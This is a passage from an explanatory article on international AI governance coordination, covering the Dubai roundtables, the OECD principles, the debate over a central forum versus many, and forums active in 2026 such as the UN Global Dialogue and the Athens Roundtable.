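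The OECD says it revised its text's definition of an AI system in 2023 and made broader changes in 2024, including on the need for people to be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing harm. It could do this because it had member governments, permanent staff and an instruction to review the text after five years. The roundtable's organisers also wanted continuity, but a yearly meeting depends on someone deciding to hold it again.

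### The 2024 roundtable on responsible AI

Five years later, Al Olama took part in another AI round table at the same summit. The World Governments Summit's speaker page for Prof. Eric Xing lists the two-and-a-half-hour meeting, "Towards a Future of Responsible AI", on 14 February 2024. In the published proceedings, the UAE Government mentioned the appointment of an AI minister in 2017 but not the earlier roundtables. There is no good reason to count the meeting as the third in the series, although it had the same host and a similar subject.

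The guests were also rather different. Most of the 33 delegates came from companies, including the chief executives of Nvidia and Palantir. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also attended. The US government sent the head of its patent office. Neither Russell nor Tallinn, who both attended in 2018, is on the list.

The delegates wanted a global ethical code, ideally under a body such as the UN. They noted that about 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines already existed and worried about fragmented regulation. But they opposed heavy regulation, because developers would move to the countries with the fewest rules. They preferred to rely on existing laws and to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies build it. Part of their reasoning is now outdated. They argued that there was nothing to fear from AI because it had little ability to deal with the real world, and that the systems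 of the time could not reason or plan.

### One forum or many

The Dubai plan raised the still unresolved question of whether one central forum should coordinate AI governance or many overlapping forums can do it better. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) looked for lessons in the history of other international institutions.

The best argument for a central forum is that AI crosses borders and a patchwork of rules and forums leaves gaps. If one group of countries adopts strict rules, a developer may be able to move to another. Governments can also choose whichever forum suits them and ignore the rest. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* described a "global governance deficit", in which compliance often depends on goodwill. A single forum would also help small countries, which cannot afford to send experts to every meeting. Some delegates to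 the 2024 round table feared that rules made by the few countries where the main AI providers operate could harm everyone else.

On the other hand, a forum that includes everyone may take years to agree, and may agree only on vague principles. A smaller group can move faster and let others join later. The OECD's experts finished their work in about five months, and the G20, which includes China and Russia, soon welcomed the resulting principles. With several forums, one bad institution or one veto also does not stop everything. Different problems need different experts, too. Aviation authorities know about drones but have little to contribute on medical privacy.

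The best form of international coordination probably depends on the task. A central body should assess the evidence, because governments can then argue about policy from the same facts. Specialised bodies can set rules for drones or medical devices. Limits on the most capable AI systems would require the participation of the few countries that can build them, above all the United States and China. A larger forum would not help much if either stayed away.

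The UN's advisers recommended a scientific panel, a global fund and an AI office within the UN secretariat, but not a new agency, according to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) similarly proposed a roadmap anchored in the UN to bring some order to the growing number of AI governance efforts.

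### Coordination in 2026

By 2026 there were many more forums than in 2018, and none was clearly in charge. The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in the UK in November 2023 has since moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. If "revolving" meant a change of host, this series most closely resembles the platform that The Future Society described. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, but the United States and the UK declined to sign the one in Paris.

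The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is closer to the idea of a central forum. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The main themes included unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children. A new UN scientific panel presented its first report at the dialogue and warned that current safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities (IISD, 2026). The panel resembles the one the UAE's strategy had called for.

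Even so, the UN had plenty of competition. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) counted the dialogue among several major meetings within about six weeks, including a G7 summit where heads of AI companies joined the leaders. China has its own Global AI Governance Initiative and a separate action plan, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists alongside the UN's efforts. The UN has therefore added a forum that every country can join, but it has not replaced the others.

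Several people link these forums to Dubai. Al Olama sat on the UN advisory body that recommended the scientific panel. Miailhe later founded AI Safety Connect and opened its meeting in New Delhi, where Tallinn also spoke, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The UAE has also stayed involved, with one of its officials co-chairing a governance dialogue in Geneva in July 2025 with France's AI envoy, according to Digital Watch's *Closing remarks*. The co-chairs produced ten "pillars" that could feed into the UN's dialogue, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. But none of these sources traces a current forum back to the Dubai roundtable, and people who work on AI governance would tend to meet in several places anyway.

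The Future Society now runs its own regular forum, the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. It held the seventh edition in London in December 2025 with 140 participants, in partnership with the OECD and UNESCO, according to its *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). This series seems to have lasted much longer than the Dubai one, and it doesn't depend on a single government as host.

Holding more meetings has not made it clear what the meetings achieve. *Report Launch* (Global Network Initiative, 2026) describes a discussion of AI governance in Geneva, two days after the UN's dialogue opened, among 180 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Their discussion groups concluded that international efforts had created places to talk but had not made clear how participants' views affected the results. The same was true of the 2018 roundtable. Its participants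 gave their views to a minister in private, and its action plan is still not public.
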